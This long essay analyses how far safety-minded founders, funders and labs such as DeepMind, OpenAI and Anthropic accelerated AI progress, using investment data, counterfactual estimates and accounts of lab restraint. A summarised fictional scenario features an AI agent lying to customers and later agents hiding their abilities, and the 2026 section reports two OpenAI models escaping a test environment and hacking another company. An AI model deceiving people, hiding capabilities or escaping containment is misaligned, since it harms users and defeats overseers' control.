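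Several people were clearly capable of developing RLHF, and its commercial value became obvious as language models improved. If safety researchers had not worked on it, it might have arrived a year or two later, but supervised training would have filled some of the gap. RLHF therefore probably accounts for less of ChatGPT's effect than the "most" that Habryka first attributed to it. If someone else would have developed it soon afterwards, that reduces both the benefits and the harm of Christiano's work, because other researchers could have started on the deeper problems almost as early.

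### AI investment from 2022 to 2026

Neither man could see in early 2023 how large the boom would become. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly capital spending by the largest cloud companies. Most of that spending now goes on data centers and chips. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, publishes totals for corporate investment in AI, which include takeovers as well as new funding.

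| Year | Capital spending by large cloud companies | Corporate AI investment | Private funding for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | About $235 billion | About $4 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $189 billion | About $29 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $252 billion | $34 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $582 billion | More than $100 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion (partly forecast) | Not yet known | Not yet known |

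The figures for generative AI (systems that produce text and images) come from Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), except the 2025 figure, which is based on the growth of more than 200% reported in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The 2025 total for corporate investment comes from Digital Applied (2026). The totals for 2022 and 2023 come from an older edition of the index and may not be fully comparable.

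The 2026 forecast for capital spending may be slightly high. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates from company accounts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of the year. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Silicon Canals cites an estimate that AI accounts for about 75% of the 2026 total, and the share in 2022 was certainly smaller. The columns also overlap, since companies spend some of the money they raise on renting data centers.

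Against these figures, Habryka's guess of $200–500 billion for all AI investment in 2023 looks reasonable. So does his $10 billion for ChatGPT's effect, at least for that year. Funding for generative AI rose by about $25 billion in 2023, so he would be right if ChatGPT caused two-fifths of the increase. But $10 billion may be far too low for the whole boom. If capital spending had stayed at its 2022 level, the cloud companies would have spent about $950 billion less between 2023 and 2026. ChatGPT would only have to account for about 1% of that difference to have added $10 billion.

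### ChatGPT or the models that followed

Analysts often date the boom from ChatGPT's release. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that growth had been "particularly strong since ChatGPT was launched". The timing partly supports this, but capital spending fell slightly in 2023, and total corporate investment fell by about a fifth. Interest rates were high that year, and Our World in Data warns that they and the general mood of investors also affect the corporate figures.

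Data centers take a year or two to build, which explains some of the delay. Companies also moved money from ordinary servers to AI chips within budgets that hardly changed, so the 2023 total doesn't show their full response. But spending had already been growing by about 28% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that pace, it would have reached $204 billion in 2023 and $261 billion in 2024, more than the companies spent in either year. Spending rose above the earlier trend only in 2025, after the companies had seen GPT-4, its competitors and the first reasoning models.

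GPT-4 is the strongest reason not to give ChatGPT most of the credit. OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Christiano expected the public to discover by GPT-4's release at the latest how good language models had become. Language-model start-ups were also already raising money at valuations of billions of dollars.

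Suppose ChatGPT had never come out and GPT-4 had started the boom instead. If investors and engineers needed a fixed amount of time to respond, their whole response would have come about 15 weeks later, near the top of Habryka's range. If they responded mainly to how good the models were, GPT-4 would have impressed them just as much without ChatGPT, and the delay would have been much shorter. OpenAI and Google already had plenty of money, so they could also have continued their research during the extra months.

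The truth is probably between these two cases, which suggests that ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by a few weeks to about three months. The effect could be larger if OpenAI would otherwise have offered GPT-4 only to paying developers, because the public might then have waited longer for a good free chatbot. But Microsoft was already building one, so a delay of several years seems very unlikely.

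### If ChatGPT made investment grow faster

Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long, instead of adding up dollars. This approach matters most if the release changed how fast investment grew. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending by five large companies has grown about 70% a year since March 2023. Before ChatGPT, spending by a similar group had grown about 28% a year.

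Suppose that without ChatGPT it had continued to grow 28% a year from its 2023 level. Each year the actual total would have pulled ahead by a factor of 1.33 (1.7 ÷ 1.28), and after three years it would have been about 2.3 times as high. If the compute for the largest training runs had followed spending, that would be worth about 19 weeks. Few people would give ChatGPT credit for all of the faster growth, so the speed-up depends on its share:

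| Share of the faster growth due to ChatGPT | After three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 25% | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 10 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 100% | 19 weeks | 39 weeks |

Christiano's one to four weeks corresponds to a share of roughly 5–20% over three years, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks to about 40–80%. Both ranges are compatible with the actual boom, so the data can't show which is right. The lower range seems more plausible, given how soon GPT-4 followed and how many other successful models have come out since. But if companies spend because their rivals do, an early push could have had a larger effect than the lower range suggests.

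The table's figures are too low because they leave out two effects. AI's share of capital spending has risen, so spending on AI has grown faster than the total. Slower growth in compute would also have slowed progress in algorithms.

But spending can't grow 70% a year for much longer. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Vanguard's forecasts level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. On the slower path, spending would keep growing and reach about $870 billion in 2030. Spending in the boom would then go from about 2.4 times the slower path's level in 2026 to 1.4 times in 2030. That smaller lead could still put progress about three months ahead, because effective compute grows more slowly once budgets stop rising, but ChatGPT would again account for only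 part of the gain. If the slower path later reached the same limit, the boom would mostly have moved spending forward by some years. It could still bring forward AGI due in 2028, but would make much less difference if AGI were due in 2040.

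## The founders and funders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

If training GPT-3 and releasing ChatGPT changed the date, the people who made OpenAI possible share some of the responsibility. People who feared advanced AI helped start DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. Each company also led to the next. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to keep Google, which had bought DeepMind, from reaching AGI first, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

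### DeepMind's first investors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who founded LessWrong, was one of the first people to take the dangers of superintelligent AI seriously. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had also given money to Yudkowsky's research institute.

*Book review* recounts that Thiel was willing to invest in DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few people shared its ambitions. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Tallinn and Musk also invested, but DeepMind still ran short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014.

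The introduction therefore mattered most in 2010, when a start-up aiming at AGI had few other sources of money. If the idea really was mainstream by 2012, Hassabis could probably have found another investor within about two years. That delay would hardly have slowed deep learning, since AlexNet came from Toronto and Google already had its own neural-network team.

DeepMind's founders were also interested in AGI before they met Thiel. By 2023 Shane Legg had been thinking about it for more than twenty years, according to TIME. He used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted colleagues who didn't. One LessWrong user recalls hearing that Yudkowsky had accidentally convinced one of the founders to work on AGI.

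Altman has given Yudkowsky much more credit. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the message, in which Altman also said that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman knows why he started OpenAI, so his statement is useful evidence. But Yudkowsky considers the acceleration of AGI a disaster and had been criticising companies like Altman's, so the compliment was partly a taunt. "More than anyone else" is also hard to take literally, given what Nvidia and the inventors of the transformer contributed. Even if Yudkowsky did inspire the decision to start OpenAI, others might have made a similar decision a little later without him.

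### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Altman gave a different reason in his emails from the time. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this and many later messages.

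So Altman used a form of the trend argument to justify founding OpenAI. If AI was coming anyway, the lab could change who controlled it. But he didn't say how long AI would take without OpenAI, so his argument didn't settle whether founding the lab would bring the date forward.

Musk was especially frightened of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Brockman and Sutskever recalling his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

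Fear of Google also shaped OpenAI's announcement. Musk thought $100 million would make the project sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. According to OpenAI's account in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, roughly a seventh of the pledge in total. The pledge may have helped OpenAI more with recruitment than with its budget.

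Recruitment also influenced what OpenAI published. In January 2016 an acquaintance warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". If OpenAI's papers helped its competitors, that was partly because OpenAI shared its work to attract good researchers.

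### The trial of 2026

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after a dispute over who would control it. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its purpose as a charity. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

Musk testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, dates the conversation to 2015. In the version that Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes, Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived. Musk concluded that the world needed "the opposite of Google", which he took to be an open-source non-profit. He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer,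 2026).

Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and describing a private conversation from a decade earlier, so his account needs some support. The emails support his main point, because Altman named Google as the reason in 2015, long before the lawsuit, but they don't show that one insult was decisive.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, disputed Musk's motives for suing but also presented Google as the rival. According to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*, he told the jury that OpenAI needed its for-profit arm, created in 2019, to buy computing power and pay scientists well enough to compete with DeepMind.

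On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the advisory verdict, and Musk said he would appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, and nobody had asked it to decide whether they had sped up AI.

### Open Philanthropy's grant

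In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the reason for the grant was this partnership rather than the work the money would pay for. Open Philanthropy wanted to influence one of the few companies trying to build transformative AI, help safety research gain respect, and get to know leading researchers. It thought AI might transform society within 20 years, and that OpenAI would in that case be fairly likely to become "an extraordinarily important organization". OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support.

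Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties.

The grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding, which happened 15 months earlier. A participant in the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says it is a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. The participant recalls Altman's attitude as closer to a friendly invitation than a plea for money.

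Even so, $30 million was a lot for OpenAI, about a fifth of all the donations it later reported, if that total includes the grant. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000, for at most $12 million in equipment. One year's instalment of the grant would have covered most of that. But Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI team had around 100,000 GPUs, so the grant could not have given OpenAI the world's largest training runs.

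Open Philanthropy's endorsement may have been worth more to OpenAI than its money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI did not need the cash, it must have been getting something else: recognition as a serious safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Such approval could have encouraged cautious researchers to join OpenAI, but it can't explain the two most important examples, Amodei and Christiano, who were already there.

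### Anthropic's founders and investors

Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million and included money from Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. FTX invested $500 million the following year.

These investors took a smaller scientific risk than Thiel had, because GPT-3 already worked and several of Anthropic's founders had helped build it. Other language-model companies were attracting large sums by 2022, so Anthropic could probably have raised money elsewhere, perhaps from investors who wanted products sooner.

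The founders hoped to do safety research on the most capable models and set an example for other companies. In the comments on *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*, Habryka wrote that most of Anthropic's staff worked on making models more capable, partly to have good models for research but even more to get "a seat at the table" with the other labs. Another reader asked why he had left out the possibility that they simply wanted to build AGI before anyone else.

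### Guesses at the total speed-up

Nobody has measured the combined effect of these people. The published figures are personal judgements, mostly from short comments online:

| Source | Whose effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A former AI hobbyist, 2023 | The safety and rationalist communities | Less than 4 years |
| An angry reader, 2023 | The same | About 5 years on average |
| Apparently Habryka, 2023 | The same | 3% chance of more than 10 years |
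| A critic of Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic | 3 to 5 months |
| Christiano, before GPT-4's release | OpenAI | Meaningful, but smaller than LessWrong users think |

The first three come from the discussion under *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*. The hobbyist, who later moved into safety research, granted that the labs might have started serious work on AGI ten years early, but expected that anyone starting later would have made up most of the gap with better chips, which gamers would have paid for anyway. The estimate therefore depends on whether AGI needs a long sequence of discoveries, and the hobbyist doubted that it does.

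The angry reader gave no reasoning for the figure of five years. The third commenter called an average of ten years "quite extreme", but also thought that an early arrival of AGI had been far from inevitable. A member of the team that runs LessWrong was surprised that the estimates were so low, having assumed that people had 10 to 40 years in mind.

An average speed-up of five years is barely compatible with a 3% chance of a speed-up of more than ten. If the speed-ups of more than ten years averaged 12, the other 97% of cases would have to average about 4.8 years. The combined effect of GPT-3 and ChatGPT seems to be far smaller than that. But estimates for single decisions assume that the labs already exist, so the labs as a whole could have had a larger effect.

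The critic of Anthropic reasoned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it had a competitor, and that without one it could have waited longer before each new product. The critic also thought that releasing a product early sped up AI progress by more than the months saved on the release itself, because the product attracted money and talent sooner.

The essay's author reasonably replied that releasing a product months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months, because research would have continued in the meantime and GPT-4 was coming anyway. Mallaby's report that a rumour about Anthropic hurried ChatGPT supports the first step of the critic's argument, but the whole release probably brought AGI forward by only a few weeks to three months. The estimate of three to five months therefore looks too high for Anthropic's effect up to mid-2023.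 It was also made too early to cover anything Anthropic has done since.

Christiano criticised OpenAI for taking too little account of the harm from speeding up AI. But he thought that LessWrong users greatly exaggerated the speed-up, and that it probably wasn't OpenAI's most important effect, good or bad. He guessed that reaching advanced AI a year earlier would reduce humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. He reported that many people at OpenAI believed that better hardware and research elsewhere largely determined when advanced AI would arrive.

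### Whether others would have built such labs

Most of the researchers would have worked on AI anyway. One reader of the Lightcone post named Sutskever, Hinton and Hassabis as people who had not needed LessWrong to become interested in AI. OpenAI's early recruits also had excellent alternatives. OpenAI at first offered its founding team $175,000 each. Hours before the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing to outbid OpenAI, which added $100,000 to each salary the next day. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one recruit about $1.25 million a year and was paying another candidate $800,000.

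This is good evidence that the stated aim of building AGI, together with the promise to benefit everyone, attracted people whom money alone would not have. It is weaker evidence that AI progress sped up, because OpenAI mostly moved researchers from one lab to another. Sutskever came from Google, and Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever. If Sutskever had stayed, he might have argued for larger language models at Google, which invented the transformer.

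OpenAI did not start with a plan to scale either. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, and that large computing clusters helped but mattered less. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that, given enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He had been impressed partly by recent work at Google and Facebook, so OpenAI's rivals had seen some of the same evidence. OpenAI was more willing to act on that evidence, and its founders' interest in AGI probably made it easier to do so.

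The early money was harder to replace than the people. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), recalling that an interest in it could ruin a career. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). His fame and his promise to fill any funding gap probably helped bring in other donors. Without him, Altman might have started a smaller lab or waited for another billionaire.

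Once OpenAI existed, ordinary companies soon took an interest. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, in return for help with Microsoft's cloud service. Musk testified that he was the only person at OpenAI who could get Satya Nadella to answer the phone. That may be true of the first deal, but Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, after Musk had left. The first funders were harder to replace than the later ones, who gave far more money but had many substitutes.

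It is less clear whether companies that didn't believe in AGI would have paid for the same research. A LessWrong writer argued that believers, not ordinary financial incentives, were still driving progress towards AGI, and that no major organisation outside the three labs had a serious plan to reach it. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have since joined the race. But they joined after ChatGPT's success, and xAI belongs to one of OpenAI's founders, so their entry doesn't show what would have happened without the original believers.

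The probabilities of each link also have to be multiplied. Suppose there was a 50% chance that DeepMind would have failed without its safety-minded backers, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind. If OpenAI brought AGI forward by two years, the safety community's expected speed-up through this route would be six months. Its direct influence on Altman and Musk would add more. A total speed-up of several months to about three years seems plausible, but five years would require nearly every link to have been essential.

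### Safety teams and public attention

The same people may have gained something in return, because safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI could work on the most capable models and talk to the people building them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Habryka with a long list of the team's research, including how to supervise very capable models and how a model might learn the wrong goal. Habryka thought much of that work served mainly to make alignment research look respectable. Shah agreed that some of it did, including much of his own, but argued that this was worth doing.

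One LessWrong user thought that DeepMind and OpenAI were far better leaders for the field than the financial firms and indifferent technology companies that might otherwise have led it. This would be a benefit even if the two labs hadn't sped up AI progress. If Google or Facebook would have reached the same point only a year later, having more careful leaders might have justified losing that year, but not if competition made them behave much like the companies that would have led instead.

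Any speed-up caused by warnings about AI also has to be weighed against their benefits. The LessWrong team member who had expected estimates of 10 to 40 years would not have given up the forum's whole history for five more years before AGI. That person thought that without the forum, people would have put perhaps a hundredth as much effort into the alignment problem. The comparison assumes that the warnings could not have been given without also helping the labs get started. Yudkowsky could presumably have described the danger without introducing anyone to Thiel, although the description itself drew some people towards AGI.

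Public attention to AI is harder to credit to the founders. Altman argues in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that releasing early versions of AI gave people time to form intuitions about it and adapt. But powerful AI from another company would have attracted attention too, so OpenAI's releases helped people prepare only if they brought public awareness forward by more than they brought AGI forward.

### Anthropic in 2026

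Anthropic now faces the sharpest version of the criticism OpenAI faced earlier. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first. The organisers also object that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

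Anthropic has long defended its strategy by arguing that others will build powerful AI whether or not it takes part, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Altman gave Musk much the same reason for starting OpenAI in 2015.

*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company with Anthropic's stated concerns should close. It points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which can legally weigh other goals against profit, and dismisses the fear of investor lawsuits as a terrible excuse for risking everyone's lives. It also asks defenders who favour a shutdown only under certain conditions to specify the conditions.

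Closing Anthropic in 2026 would probably change the date of AGI less than never founding it would have. OpenAI and Google have models of similar quality, and they could hire its staff and rent its chips. The essayist who answered the critic of Anthropic in 2023 had worried in mid-2022 that a careful lab would speed up the race, but argued that after ChatGPT the race was under way and one more competitor added less to it. A shutdown could still have a larger effect if it led governments or other companies to slow down.

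## Whether a delay would have lasted

Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies might have started serious work on AGI years later, but cheaper chips could have let them recover much of the lost time.

### What cheaper chips would recover

According to the hardware overhang argument, gamers and ordinary businesses pay for better chips whether or not anyone trains large neural networks, so a training run of a given size gets cheaper every year. Eventually somebody with a modest budget tries one. If it works, investors can quickly fund a few much larger runs, because each still costs little for a big technology company.

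The former hobbyist used this argument to support the view that even a ten-year head start had brought AGI forward by less than 48 months. In the hobbyist's alternative 2023, gamers can still buy a powerful graphics card like Nvidia's RTX 4090, though perhaps with fewer of the circuits that Nvidia adds for neural networks. As such cards get cheaper, more people experiment with large networks, until one of them convinces investors. The 48 months would give the latecomers one or two extra generations of chips.

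Suppose a training run costs $100 million, which is too much for anyone who isn't already convinced that it will work. The time until a more sceptical buyer can afford it depends mostly on whether algorithms improve during the wait:

| Yearly improvement | Time to fall to $10 million | Time to fall to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.4×, algorithms unchanged | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |
| Chips 1.49×, algorithms unchanged | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
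| Chips 1.4×, algorithms 1.6× | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Chips 1.4×, algorithms 2.5× | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Chips 1.49×, algorithms 2.5× | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |

At a rate of 1.4, chips double in value for money about every two years. Epoch AI estimates the rate for AI chips since 2023 at 1.49. Dario Amodei gave a similar figure for chips and algorithms together in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, saying that the cost of a given quality of model falls roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost $1 million 3.3 years later.

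However, these rates come from a world in which the labs existed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers made while scaling up, and writes that progress on them "tends to correlate with access to compute". If he is right, a world that invested little in AI would also have found better algorithms more slowly, and the wait would have been closer to 6 or 14 years than to 4.

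AI companies now also pay for much of the progress in chips. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is for products that Nvidia and others designed for AI customers, with very fast memory and links between thousands of chips. Gamers have little use for those links. If chips had improved by only 25% a year without AI customers, and algorithms had not changed, the fall to $1 million would have taken about 21 years.

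A low price doesn't guarantee a large supply. Latecomers could have bought a few thousand gaming cards cheaply, but nobody would have built the data centers or extra chip factories they needed to go further. A new factory takes four to five years to build, so their rapid catch-up might have stalled once they needed hundreds of thousands of chips.

The same rates give a rough test of the hobbyist's 48 months. During a ten-year delay, chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 to 1.49 a year would multiply the compute a given budget buys by 29 to 54. If effective compute then grew tenfold a year, as in the earlier examples, the better chips would save the latecomers about a year and a half, and they would finish more than eight years late. If algorithms had also improved 2.5-fold a year throughout the delay, they would finish about four and a half years late.

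Getting below four years therefore requires something else, such as a sudden rise in budgets. A company that saw a $1 million model succeed could perhaps pay for a $100 million one next, a jump that equals two years of growth at tenfold a year. So the hobbyist's figure is possible but optimistic. Cheaper chips would have shortened a long delay, perhaps by half if algorithms had kept improving, but they probably would not have removed it.

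### A scenario with no safety movement

In 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum turned the overhang argument into a story. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet and the transformer still appear, but companies are years slower to buy GPUs for neural networks. Cloud companies sell crude language models as a dull business service that few people notice until 2025.

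Hobbyists then find that much larger datasets make the models better, but can't afford to scale up much further. The big firms quietly copy them. By this time a model as large as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars to train rather than a hundred million or more, so executives can approve it without asking investors. At the beginning of 2027 the companies put billions into training on the latest chips, and soon have models well beyond GPT-4. They use these models internally while the public thinks progress has stalled.

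Nobody in the story has much interest in safety. When a telephone company's AI agent closes complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited, the company apologises and buys monitoring software. Later agents hide some of their abilities, and nobody checks for this. Safety becomes urgent only after AI agents have taken over many decisions in finance and logistics, when it is probably too late. Progress starts later than in our world, but it ends at about the same time and much more abruptly.

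The author says that none of this is evidence. The story is a reply to the assumption, which the author considers equally fictional, that without the safety-minded labs AI progress would have been slower and the world would have had more time to make AI safe.

The warning is reasonable, but the story's ending depends on some convenient assumptions. European regulators press ASML during the pandemic to license its chipmaking technology to several other firms, so the industry can make enough advanced chips when demand suddenly rises. Without that unlikely deal, the final burst would have been slower. The author also assumes that Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to warn about the technology, never worry about it. The real Hinton began to warn the public in 2023, after language models had improved faster than he expected. He might have done the same whenever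 such models appeared, though fewer safety researchers would have been ready to respond.

### How quickly followers have caught up

If rivals always match a new model within months, it may seem that no single lab can matter much to the date. The gaps have in fact been fairly short:

| Leading model | Follower | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Naver's HyperClova | 12 months |
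| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, which researchers could download | 24 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra (announcement) | 9 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download | 16 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download | 4 months |

The last row concerns reasoning models. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics and programming problems.

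Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's judgement that by late 2026 the leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the strongest open models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so his range is also a rough guide to how far open models lag. Amodei has campaigned for export controls on China and is not a neutral judge, but his company's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also describes Chinese labs as "not far behind" on model intelligence.

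These gaps measure how fast companies can copy a success, and the history of o1 shows how much copying differs from discovery. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's researchers got the results that convinced them to scale up reasoning models in mid-2023. OpenAI released o1-preview more than a year later, and no other lab released an equivalent in that time. DeepSeek released one four months after o1-preview, even though OpenAI had hidden the model's reasoning from users, partly to stop rivals from training on it. DeepSeek's release came about a year and a half after OpenAI's first convincing results.

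The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI spent much of that period making the method work at scale, and other labs may have been developing something similar in private. Even so, a rival that knows a method works can give it money and staff immediately, without first trying several that fail.

The evidence from GPT-3 is similar. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities found nine models comparable to GPT-3 that other developers built before OPT-175B. Cottier doubted that any of them was an independent discovery, because the long gap between GPT-3 and HyperClova suggests that most of the projects began after GPT-3 came out.

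Cottier nevertheless guessed that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, somebody else would have reached the same results in about six months. Six months seems short for a field in which most projects had not started, but the guess is plausible mainly because DeepMind was already scaling up its own language models.

Followers who depend on a leader would slow down if the leader did. *America First*, an essay about competition in open models, argues that a coordinated slowdown of American labs would probably also slow open models in the rest of the world. If the frontier stopped moving, a developer six months behind could reach it in about six months, but would then have to find the next step alone. Chinese developers are talented and might manage it, but probably not as fast as they have been catching up.

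### What restraint by single labs has bought

A lab can also hold back a model, a paper or a training run. If it acts alone, it can't delay the most advanced models by much more than its lead, because the runner-up soon passes it. If a company is two months ahead and pauses for six, it delays the most advanced models by about two months, plus any time its rivals lose because they have nothing new to copy.

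OpenAI made an early attempt at delay with GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By August, two computer scientists who had recently finished their master's degrees had published a copy, after spending about $50,000 on cloud computing. The policy kept a full-sized GPT-2 from the public for about six months. It hardly slowed research, since OpenAI had described the method in its paper and Nvidia trained a much larger model that summer.

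Delaying a paper can do more, because it also keeps the result secret. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to understand the models' dangers before others could build them. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models. If news of GPT-3 pushed rivals to scale up, OpenAI's wait could have postponed that push by up to four months, though it didn't stop OpenAI's own research.

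EleutherAI, the volunteer group that tried to copy GPT-3, included members who did not want to advance timelines. Those members are hard to credit with any delay, because the group never got enough GPUs for a full copy. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had enough skill to succeed. Cottier considered this overconfident, but still thought the group would have had more than a 20% chance of finishing by February 2022 with enough GPUs from the start.

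Google's restraint probably lasted longest. It announced the chatbot Meena in January 2020 and a more capable one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not let the public use either freely. It worried that false and offensive answers could damage its reputation, because people trusted it for search results. LaMDA was good enough to attract wide interest, so Google may have postponed the chatbot boom by as much as a year and a half. But two of the researchers who wanted to release a chatbot, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

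Anthropic held back the first version of Claude at about the same time. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed it by roughly six months, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to "kick off a race". He said the delay had real commercial consequences. It had less effect on the race, which OpenAI started anyway. If Claude would otherwise have caused the same rush in the summer of 2022, Anthropic postponed that rush by a few months at most, and AGI by much less. The delay may even have partly backfired, if Mallaby is right that a false rumour about Anthropic's plans hurried OpenAI.

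Anthropic did something similar in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This fits the general pattern, in which a cautious leader can give up its lead by waiting but can't delay AI progress for much longer than that lead.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

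By the summer of 2026, many people inside the labs had concluded that their companies could not slow down alone. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company.

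The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signatories fear that AI systems will soon do enough of this research to make progress faster than people can understand or control, and they note that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

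*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and John Schulman, who had led the team behind ChatGPT. Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Leo Gao, a founder of EleutherAI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

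Pachocki went further in his September essay. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He wants shared safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, with auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them.
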